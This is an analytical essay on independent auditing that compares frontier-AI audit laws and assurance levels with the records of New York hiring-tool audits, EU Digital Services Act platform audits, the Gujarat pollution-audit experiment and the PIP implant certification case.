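The developer writes the framework it is audited against, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that helps a novice complete 80% of the steps in making a toxin. An auditor who confirms that the developer ran the test and kept the promise can report substantial compliance, even if most toxicologists would have set the threshold at 40%. A pass is therefore evidence that the developer followed its process, not that its models are safe.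 The audit is still useful, because a published promise means little if nobody checks whether the company keeps it.

The penalties are modest for companies of this size. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that amount and could be less than the price of a thorough audit. Only the attorney general can sue. The law probably relies more on the embarrassment of a missing or critical report than on the fines.

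### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that mainly concern who audits AI. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI systems and models. Early drafts of SB 813 also offered developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

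Illinois requires developers to find a competent auditor by 2028, and a register like California's gives them somewhere to look. A register could also help with less dramatic products, such as the ranking program. An employer who wants that program tested has few ways today to tell a serious auditor from a consultant who is merely good at marketing. A register would help if the state removes auditors who break the standards.

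Congress is considering a similar idea. A discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains a section on audits by independent verification organisations. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, other proposals would set up a single testing body, have a government agency approve systems before release, or place outsiders permanently inside AI companies.

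### The White House accord

President Trump prefers a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

| Layer | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use |
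| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal |
| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes the problems |

The outside auditor in the third layer repeats roughly what the internal team in the second layer has already done. People who think companies have reasons not to look for problems see this repetition as the purpose of the outside audit. If the auditor and the internal team disagree, the board will want to know why.

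The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the document, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Its supporters disagree about how much it achieves. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball, writing for the news outlet of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took it as a sign that the US would stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

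The accord's main weakness is that it leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep the commitment either by commissioning a thorough examination or by hiring the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. It also applies to who receives the reports. A committee of the developer's own board is well placed to get faults fixed, but customers and the public can rely on a finding only if they see it.

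### Four levels of assurance

A reader can't tell from the words "independent" and "audit" how thoroughly the auditor looked. To make this clear, Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state which of their four assurance levels the audit reached. They emphasise that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can catch | Can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
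| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, incident records, interviews with staff | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
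| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

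The levels differ in what an auditor can report. At level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of tests, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At level 3, the auditor could state that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

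Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They gave early and late 2027 as possible dates for the two highest levels, if large investments began soon.

One of the main arguments for outside auditors is that a company may know about a fault and not disclose it. This timetable is a problem for that argument, because the audits developers can buy now offer little protection against such concealment. Auditors at level 1 largely take the company's statements at face value, and at level 2 they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

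Some of the proposal's remedies don't need new technology. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers would give auditors a source that management does not control. Auditors should also check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

The paper's authors work for more than 20 organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and UL Solutions, a product testing company. Some of these organisations, like Desai's firm, might gain work if audits became compulsory. But the paper also sets out in detail what its cheaper audits would miss, which someone trying to sell audits would usually leave out.

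### Cost and secrecy

A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost the smallest developer that Illinois covers about 0.2% of its yearly revenue, which is hard to call prohibitive. A €300,000 audit would cost a ranking program vendor with a turnover of €40 million 0.75% of that turnover, though testing one hiring program should cost far less than testing a frontier model. Desai worries that if audits become too expensive, small firms will drop out and leave gaps in the market, and wants requirements to match the risks.

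Supporters can also argue that audits save money. If 200 employers each spent €5,000 testing the same ranking program before buying it, they would spend €1 million, and most would test it badly. One good audit that all of them could read would cost less. Brundage and colleagues expect the same saving from audits of frontier models, on which thousands of companies build products. They concede that audits will always cost something, so a developer that pays for them voluntarily may be at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. This is an argument for requiring audits of all developers instead of relying on a voluntary accord.

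Secrecy is a more serious difficulty for frontier developers, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run the model without its safeguards, and every auditor with access is another possible leak. Brundage and colleagues propose methods from other industries. Companies considering a merger already let small outside teams study confidential files in closed "clean rooms". Auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, with each team seeing only its own part. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

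Some findings should stay secret too, because a report that explains exactly how a model helps with a toxin would itself be dangerous. The proposed compromise gives the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, and gives the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Without that confirmation, a company could redact criticism by calling it a trade secret. The compromise seems right, as long as the summary includes the scope, the level of assurance and the auditor's reservations.

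### Too few auditors

The best practical objection to compulsory audits is the shortage of competent assessors, which also helped persuade the EU's legislators to choose internal control. An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand machine learning, computer security, company governance and perhaps virology. Hardly any organisation has all this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

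The methods are also immature. It is still "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Brundage and colleagues add that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. This makes the Illinois law's reference to generally accepted auditing standards hard to apply, because those standards cover how auditors should gather evidence and stay impartial, but not how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

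The UK government has tried to develop the market for audits without requiring anyone to buy them. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 British firms that sell some form of AI assurance, 84 of which specialise in it. The government considered accrediting these firms but judged that the technical standards were not ready, so it chose to start with individual auditors, through a code of ethics, an agreed list of skills and eventually professional certification. This order is sensible because the quality of an audit depends more on the auditor than on the standards, but voluntary certification does little to increase demand for audits.

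In the United States, the accountants' professional body has joined with AIUC, an AI standards and insurance company, to combine a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai regards this as progress but warns that better methods don't make the auditors who use them independent. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that has inspected the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and other firms. The new body would set standards, repeat some audits to check their results, and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

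Supporters also reply that a profession grows once somebody requires its services. When Britain introduced compulsory company audits in 1844, the auditor was often a shareholder with no training in accounts, and English accountants did not get a chartered national institute until 1880. But Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856, before that institute existed, and restored it for companies in general only in 1900. Illinois has given AI auditors about eighteen months to prepare.

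## The view that required audits produce little, and the record so far

Supporters of compulsory audits expect auditors to improve with practice and companies to fix what the auditors find, while sceptics expect little more than paperwork. Two laws now provide some evidence. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced three rounds of audit reports on the largest online platforms.

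### What the sceptics predict

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditing had spread through British hospitals, universities and other public services, and argued that it often did more to reassure people than to improve the services. An auditor can't judge thousands of lessons, so she checks whether the university has a system for judging them. The university learns which records she wants and produces them, and the next audit goes well whether or not the teaching has improved. The vendor of the ranking program could likewise hold every meeting its bias-testing policy requires and file the minutes, even if the program treats women unfairly.

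Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) describes how such audits can do harm through audit-washing, the use of an inadequate audit to make a harmful or unlawful practice look acceptable. This can happen even when the auditor is honest. Suppose a vendor says its program measures applicants' honesty from their faces on video, and an audit correctly finds that the program scores men and women equally. The vendor can advertise that finding even though nobody has shown that a face reveals honesty. *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, similarly argues that audits tend to treat bias as a technical flaw to repair and leave out whether anyone should use the system at all.

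Sceptics also fear that audits will replace enforcement. A legislature can say it has acted by requiring audits, which companies pay for, rather than funding inspectors. A regulator with few staff may then accept the reports instead of investigating.

Supporters of audits reply that results may disappoint either because auditors miss faults or because nobody makes companies fix the faults that auditors find. In the second case, the remedy is stricter enforcement, and abolishing the audits would only hide the faults again. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what the auditors found and what happened next.

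### What a New York bias audit measures

New York's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless they have had it audited for bias and given the required notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The auditor must be independent, the audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary on its website.

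The audit is mostly arithmetic. If the tool decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If it only gives scores, as the ranking program does, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the sample's median score. The auditor then calculates each group's impact ratio from these shares. The groups are defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not by age or disability.

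No tool can fail this audit, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under that law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The median is also a poor guide to how employers use scores. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92, and an auditor who followed the rules exactly would publish that number. But if the recruiter invites only the top 100 applicants, 65 men and 35 women, the impact ratio for invitations is 0.54.

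*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch among several faults in the audits themselves. The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Most of the reports showed no apparent breach of the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio should be at least 0.80. But many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and the researchers show that the tools could often be in breach once those people are counted.

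An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 state their sex, half of them men. The tool selects 90 of those men and 81 of the women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. The other 400 are also half men and half women, but the auditor doesn't know that. If the tool selected 60 of those men and 30 of those women, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants is 0.74.

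Auditors also have considerable freedom in choosing their data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they may leave out certain time periods if they disclose the omission. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that pooled data in opaque ways or made questionable use of test data. They also summarise an earlier study of the law, *Auditing Work* (2024), in which auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the room for interpretation would let bad actors pick favourable results.

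The sceptics are right that this law makes auditors check something easy. But the city chose the statistic, and an auditor free to choose a different one could have compared the top 100.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city defines these as tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives the ranking program's score half the weight, but not to one that gives the score 30% and experience and a written test 35% each, unless the score can override the other two.

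Each employer judges this for itself, and no outsider can see the weights, so the best-known study of the law is hard to interpret. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The researchers give several possible reasons why 95% of employers had no report that could be found. An employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have hidden the report somewhere on its website, or commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Only some of these are violations, and a job seeker can't tell which applies, so the researchers don't conclude that all 95% were breaking the law.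 They use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count only the employers that comply.

The published reports were mostly favorable, with 96% of their 386 impact ratios above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover the tool, because publishing the ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The city's penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, and discrimination cases can cost far more. The published ratios probably describe the better tools and are weak evidence about hiring software in New York as a whole.

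This reluctance also counts against one of the sceptics' fears, because more employers would have published an audit if they thought it would protect them from enforcement.

Later searches found few more audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to process applications. The city keeps no public register, so the researchers had to search website by website. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the only public record of how the tool had performed a year earlier.

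### The state audits the city

The study by Wright and colleagues covers only the law's first months. In December 2025, the office of the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

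The Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance. The city's department had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's compliance reviews and complaint handling, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

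Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law because applicants can't complain about a missing audit if nobody told them a program had ranked them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the department when they published their study.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. DLA Piper, a law firm, warned employers in January 2026 that they might face stricter enforcement.

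New York's experience mostly supports the second explanation for disappointing results. Few employers published an audit, hardly anyone checked, and only an outside audit of the city revealed this. Yet stricter enforcement alone would produce more reports with the same defects. To make the reports worth reading, the city would also have to change the statistic, specify how auditors must handle missing data, and stop letting employers decide in private whether the law covers them.

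### How the EU audits platforms

The DSA avoids that last problem because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and every designated company needs an audit. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Under Article 37, each company must hire and pay an outside auditor at least once a year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the rules. The audit covers all the DSA's duties for such services, from clear terms and conditions to managing systemic risks, meaning risks to society such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. It also covers any official code of conduct the company has signed. The auditor must have expertise in risk management and the relevant technology, and the company must provide the data and access the auditor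 needs. A firm that sold the company other services in the past twelve months is not eligible, and the fee may not depend on the result.

Under the Commission's delegated regulation on audits, which adds detailed rules to the DSA, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty. "Positive" means that the company complied, "positive with comments" that it complied but should improve something, and "negative" that it did not comply. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor may issue a disclaimer stating that no conclusion is possible. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, and in practice a single negative conclusion makes that opinion negative. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company publishes both the audit report and its own implementation report.

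### Three rounds of opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
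| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the first round, 18 of the 19 services, all except Wikipedia, received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which draws on KPMG's figures. In the second round, Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

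These mostly negative opinions seem to refute the idea that auditors approve whatever their clients show them, but the overall opinions are a crude measure. A company that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same verdict as a company that fails 17. In 2025, X received a negative overall opinion without failing any duty, and its auditor cited the number of open Commission investigations.

Even the number of failures is uncertain. Zornetta's table for 2024 shows 39 negative conclusions, 17 of them at Booking.com, and only 8 of the 19 services received any. That is about 3% of the duties on which auditors reached a conclusion, compared with KPMG's 11%. The table probably misses some failures, because it shows none for the fashion retailer Zalando while the text describes one. The rest of the gap may arise because auditors did not all use the same categories, so anyone comparing the reports has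 to convert them to a common scale.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round on 1 December 2026, when it was still incomplete. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, found for the second year in a row that the site did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub had again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. The auditor rejected that reasoning.

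### The faults that auditors found

Auditors had to do substantial work to reach some of the negative conclusions. Zalando's auditors applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different content-removal figures from those it had published. Booking.com failed for months to send the Commission its reasons for rejecting some content, although the company had noticed this itself. At YouTube, 14% of the statements giving such reasons reached the Commission after the company's own four-day limit.

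These are faults in reporting. They matter because researchers and regulators rely on the reports, but a platform could correct every one of them without becoming any safer. Auditors also missed some faults of this kind. X reported 19,828 removals or restrictions made by automated means, but the Commission's public database contained no statement from X that mentioned automation. X's auditor still concluded that X had met its duty to submit statements. Comparing X's public report with the database would have exposed the discrepancy, but Zornetta found that few auditors made such comparisons.

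### What auditors declined to judge

Zornetta's table covers about 1,300 duties across the 19 services. Auditors gave no verdict on 110 of them. In 57 cases they lacked evidence, mostly at Booking.com and Zalando, and in the other 53 the Commission was already investigating.

The second group is harder to excuse. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* traces the practice to the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms. The coalition advised its members not to give a conclusion in many cases where the Commission was investigating the same duty, because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

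Auditors have some reason to be cautious here, since a wrong opinion could mislead the public and embarrass them. But they never see all the evidence, and the rules ask only for reasonable assurance. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty because it is under investigation. EY, Facebook's auditor, skipped 14 duties for this reason while stating that the company had cooperated fully. FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only first-round auditor to fail a platform on systemic risks, and it did so while an investigation was open. Its findings of gaps in how X had assessed its recommendation system and advertising suggest that the other firms could have reached conclusions too.

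Some audits also leave out the algorithms. Holznagel points out that EY, in its report on YouTube, said it was not vouching in any way for how the company designs, runs or monitors its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Under the DSA, auditors are expected to have the skill to audit algorithms, and much of the concern about these platforms is about what their recommendation systems promote. An audit that excludes those systems can establish that a platform explains its settings to users, but not much about what the platform shows them.

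Auditors treated systemic risk similarly. Albert found from all 19 reports that they mostly checked whether a platform had a procedure for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Several recommended clearer policies on when the company should assess a new feature before launch, but did not say whether any particular feature had needed assessment. This closely matches what Power described. By KPMG's count, auditors in 2025 gave about a third of services a clean pass on the main duty to assess systemic risks, made comments on 45%, failed 5% and declined to judge 18%.

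### Benchmarks that the platforms set

The DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. The delegated regulation points auditors to the company's own benchmarks, and in the first round many auditors used only those. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of each duty into the report and added management's definition where there was one. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

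In Holznagel's examples, Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook set that threshold at seven violations in a year, which brought a 24-hour block. An auditor who adopts Facebook's definition will check only whether the block followed the seventh violation, even though a legislator might consider seven too many.

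Holznagel argues that the regulation lets auditors use a company's measurements but not its interpretation of the law, since their task is to assess compliance with the DSA. Auditors who interpreted the law themselves would disagree with each other, but Holznagel welcomes this because open disagreement might help settle what the DSA requires. That seems right as long as the auditors publish their reasons. A company should not be found non-compliant with a duty one year and compliant the next only because a new auditor interprets one word differently.

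An audit can still be useful when its benchmark is easy. YouTube missed its own four-day target, and without the audit reports the public would not have learned that Facebook takes "frequently" to mean seven violations. A regulator that finds that threshold too lenient can now challenge it.

The Commission has also begun to supply its own benchmarks. Under its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, a user's stated age is no longer sufficient on its own, Compact notes. The guidelines are not binding, but most companies compared their child-protection measures with them in the 2026 round, according to Scott and Jahangir. This is probably the most encouraging change since the first round, because a company that departs from a public benchmark has to explain why.

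### What followed from the findings

Between 2024 and 2025, KPMG's figures improved for many duties that auditors had criticised. Negative conclusions fell from roughly 63% to 19% on the rules for public archives of advertisements and from about 26% to 5% on manipulative design, and they disappeared for recommendation systems. Results got worse for other duties. For example, negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal.

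Companies probably fixed some of the problems auditors had found, but the figures can't show how many. Four of the services were new in 2025, auditors used different tests, and KPMG itself found little evidence on whether the corrections would last. The result for recommendation systems deserves particular caution, because these duties mainly require a platform to describe how its system works and to offer a version without profiling. Facebook passed the audit of the second duty in 2024, although campaigners had complained that its users' choice did not last.

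Some companies did not correct the faults their auditors found. X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the rules, and then hired a different auditor. Pornhub received a second negative conclusion on minors a year after the first. Supporters of audits would expect this where enforcement is weak.

The Commission has become more active, and by December 2026 it had imposed €870 million in fines under the DSA, according to Scott (2026) in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. It fined AliExpress €550 million, X €120 million and Temu the remaining €200 million or so. There is little sign that audits led to these fines. The Commission had been investigating X since 2023, before the first audit reports existed, and it bases its decisions on its own findings. Temu had published no audit report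 by December 2025. AliExpress's first auditor had declined to judge 19 duties, including those on systemic risk, because of the investigation.

Audits have therefore not replaced enforcement in the EU. If anything, enforcement has displaced auditing, since auditors gave no opinion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. This weakens the sceptics' third charge, but it also complicates the defence that audits would work if regulators were stricter, because under the auditors' current practice each new investigation gives them another reason to withhold an opinion.

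The EU record supports the defenders of audits on duties that involve a deadline, a document or a published number, because auditors found many faults in how platforms met them and some of the platforms' results improved afterwards. It supports the sceptics on algorithms and systemic risks, where most auditors checked the procedure but did not assess the substance. More fines for platforms would not change that. The Commission would have to tell auditors that they must reach a conclusion even when an investigation is open, and publish more benchmarks like the one for minors. The six-week consultation it opened on 4 December 2026, on how well the DSA has worked, is an opportunity to do both.

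## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the assessor

The DSA lets each platform choose its own auditor, so X was free to change auditors after a critical report. From 2028, Illinois will let frontier developers choose theirs as long as the auditor is independent, and the AI Act lets a provider that needs a notified body choose which one. Most people accept that an assessor has a reason to please the company that hires it, but they disagree about whether rules can outweigh that reason while the company still does the hiring.

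Defenders of the usual arrangement say that a company knows which assessors understand its product, and that an assessor with a good name won't risk it for one fee. Rules can strengthen the incentive to be honest, as the DSA does by forbidding fees that depend on the result. Critics reply that the assessor still wants next year's contract. Suppose an auditor earns €25,000 a year from each of ten similar vendors, including the vendor of the ranking program. Failing one program puts that vendor's contract at risk, and the auditor could lose all ten contracts if it becomes known as strict.

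The best evidence on this question comes from textile factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a firm's certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, and some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

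Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

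- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, without warning the plant and typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

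Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. This difference suggests that the auditors' cluster of readings just under the limit did not come from plants spending only enough to comply.

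Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings across eight air and water pollutants as within the limits, while the colleges found 56%. The new rules cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so differences in the quality of the firms can't explain the result. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that auditors close to a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. The result counts against that view too, because many of these auditors could report accurately when they had a financial incentive to do so.

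Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, when the average plant discharged 191 and the limit was 30. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the reductions, probably because the regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity unless it was far over the limit.

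The evidence that plants polluted less is weaker than the evidence that auditors reported more honestly. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

### Which part of the reform worked?

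The experiment can't show which change mattered, because every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements together. The bonus came a year later, but for all of those plants at once. Reported pollution at those plants jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that it made auditors more accurate, though something else could have changed that season. There is also tentative evidence that repeat measurements improved accuracy. Once the colleges started checking plants that were still under the old rules, audit firms whose work they had recently checked became more accurate at those plants.

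Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without repeat measurements gives a dishonest auditor more money for the same false report. Repeat measurements are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors get more work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show which part a legislator should choose if they can afford only one. The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, according to a rough estimate that the researchers call far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

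### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The Gujarat auditors often reported numbers they had not measured. In Europe's best-known certification failure, the assessor visited the factory repeatedly and still missed the fraud.

To save money, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women received PIP implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). EU law required a notified body to assess such products, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

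Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, TÜV had to examine the implant's design file, audit PIP's quality system on its premises, and return periodically to check that PIP followed it. The directive allowed TÜV to make unannounced visits and order tests but did not say when it had to. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records eight visits between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced all of them in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* recounts that the fraud came to light in March 2010, when the French health authority inspected PIP, whose implants were rupturing unusually often.

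Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000. A German court asked the Court of Justice what the directive required. The judges ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. They also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation from them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June, though in a separate 2020 case it accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients.

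French courts took ten years to settle the question. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the reversal and sent the case to Paris, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In February 2021, in another of the cases, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. The Paris court also held TÜV liable that May, but it rejected many of the individual claims.

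The Cour de cassation (2023) upheld TÜV's liability and explained what the auditors missed. They had checked PIP's raw materials by looking at purchase orders. From 2002, those orders covered too little approved gel for the number of implants PIP was making, and in 2004 PIP bought none. The auditors visited that November. They also found recurring faults in sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate.

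TÜV argued that it only had to check a sample of documents, and that comparing total purchases with total production was a special investigation that required a specific suspicion. The Paris court decided that the accumulated warning signs justified an unannounced visit from September 2006. The Cour de cassation annulled part of that decision because the missing gel had already justified a visit before then.

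The case is limited evidence against letting companies choose their assessors, although critics of the practice often cite it. The Cour de cassation criticised TÜV's French subsidiary, whose staff took part in the audits, for growing steadily closer to PIP, which fits the critics' view. But the court did not find that anyone had bought a certificate, and no one can know whether an assessor chosen by the French state would have compared the gel orders with the implants.

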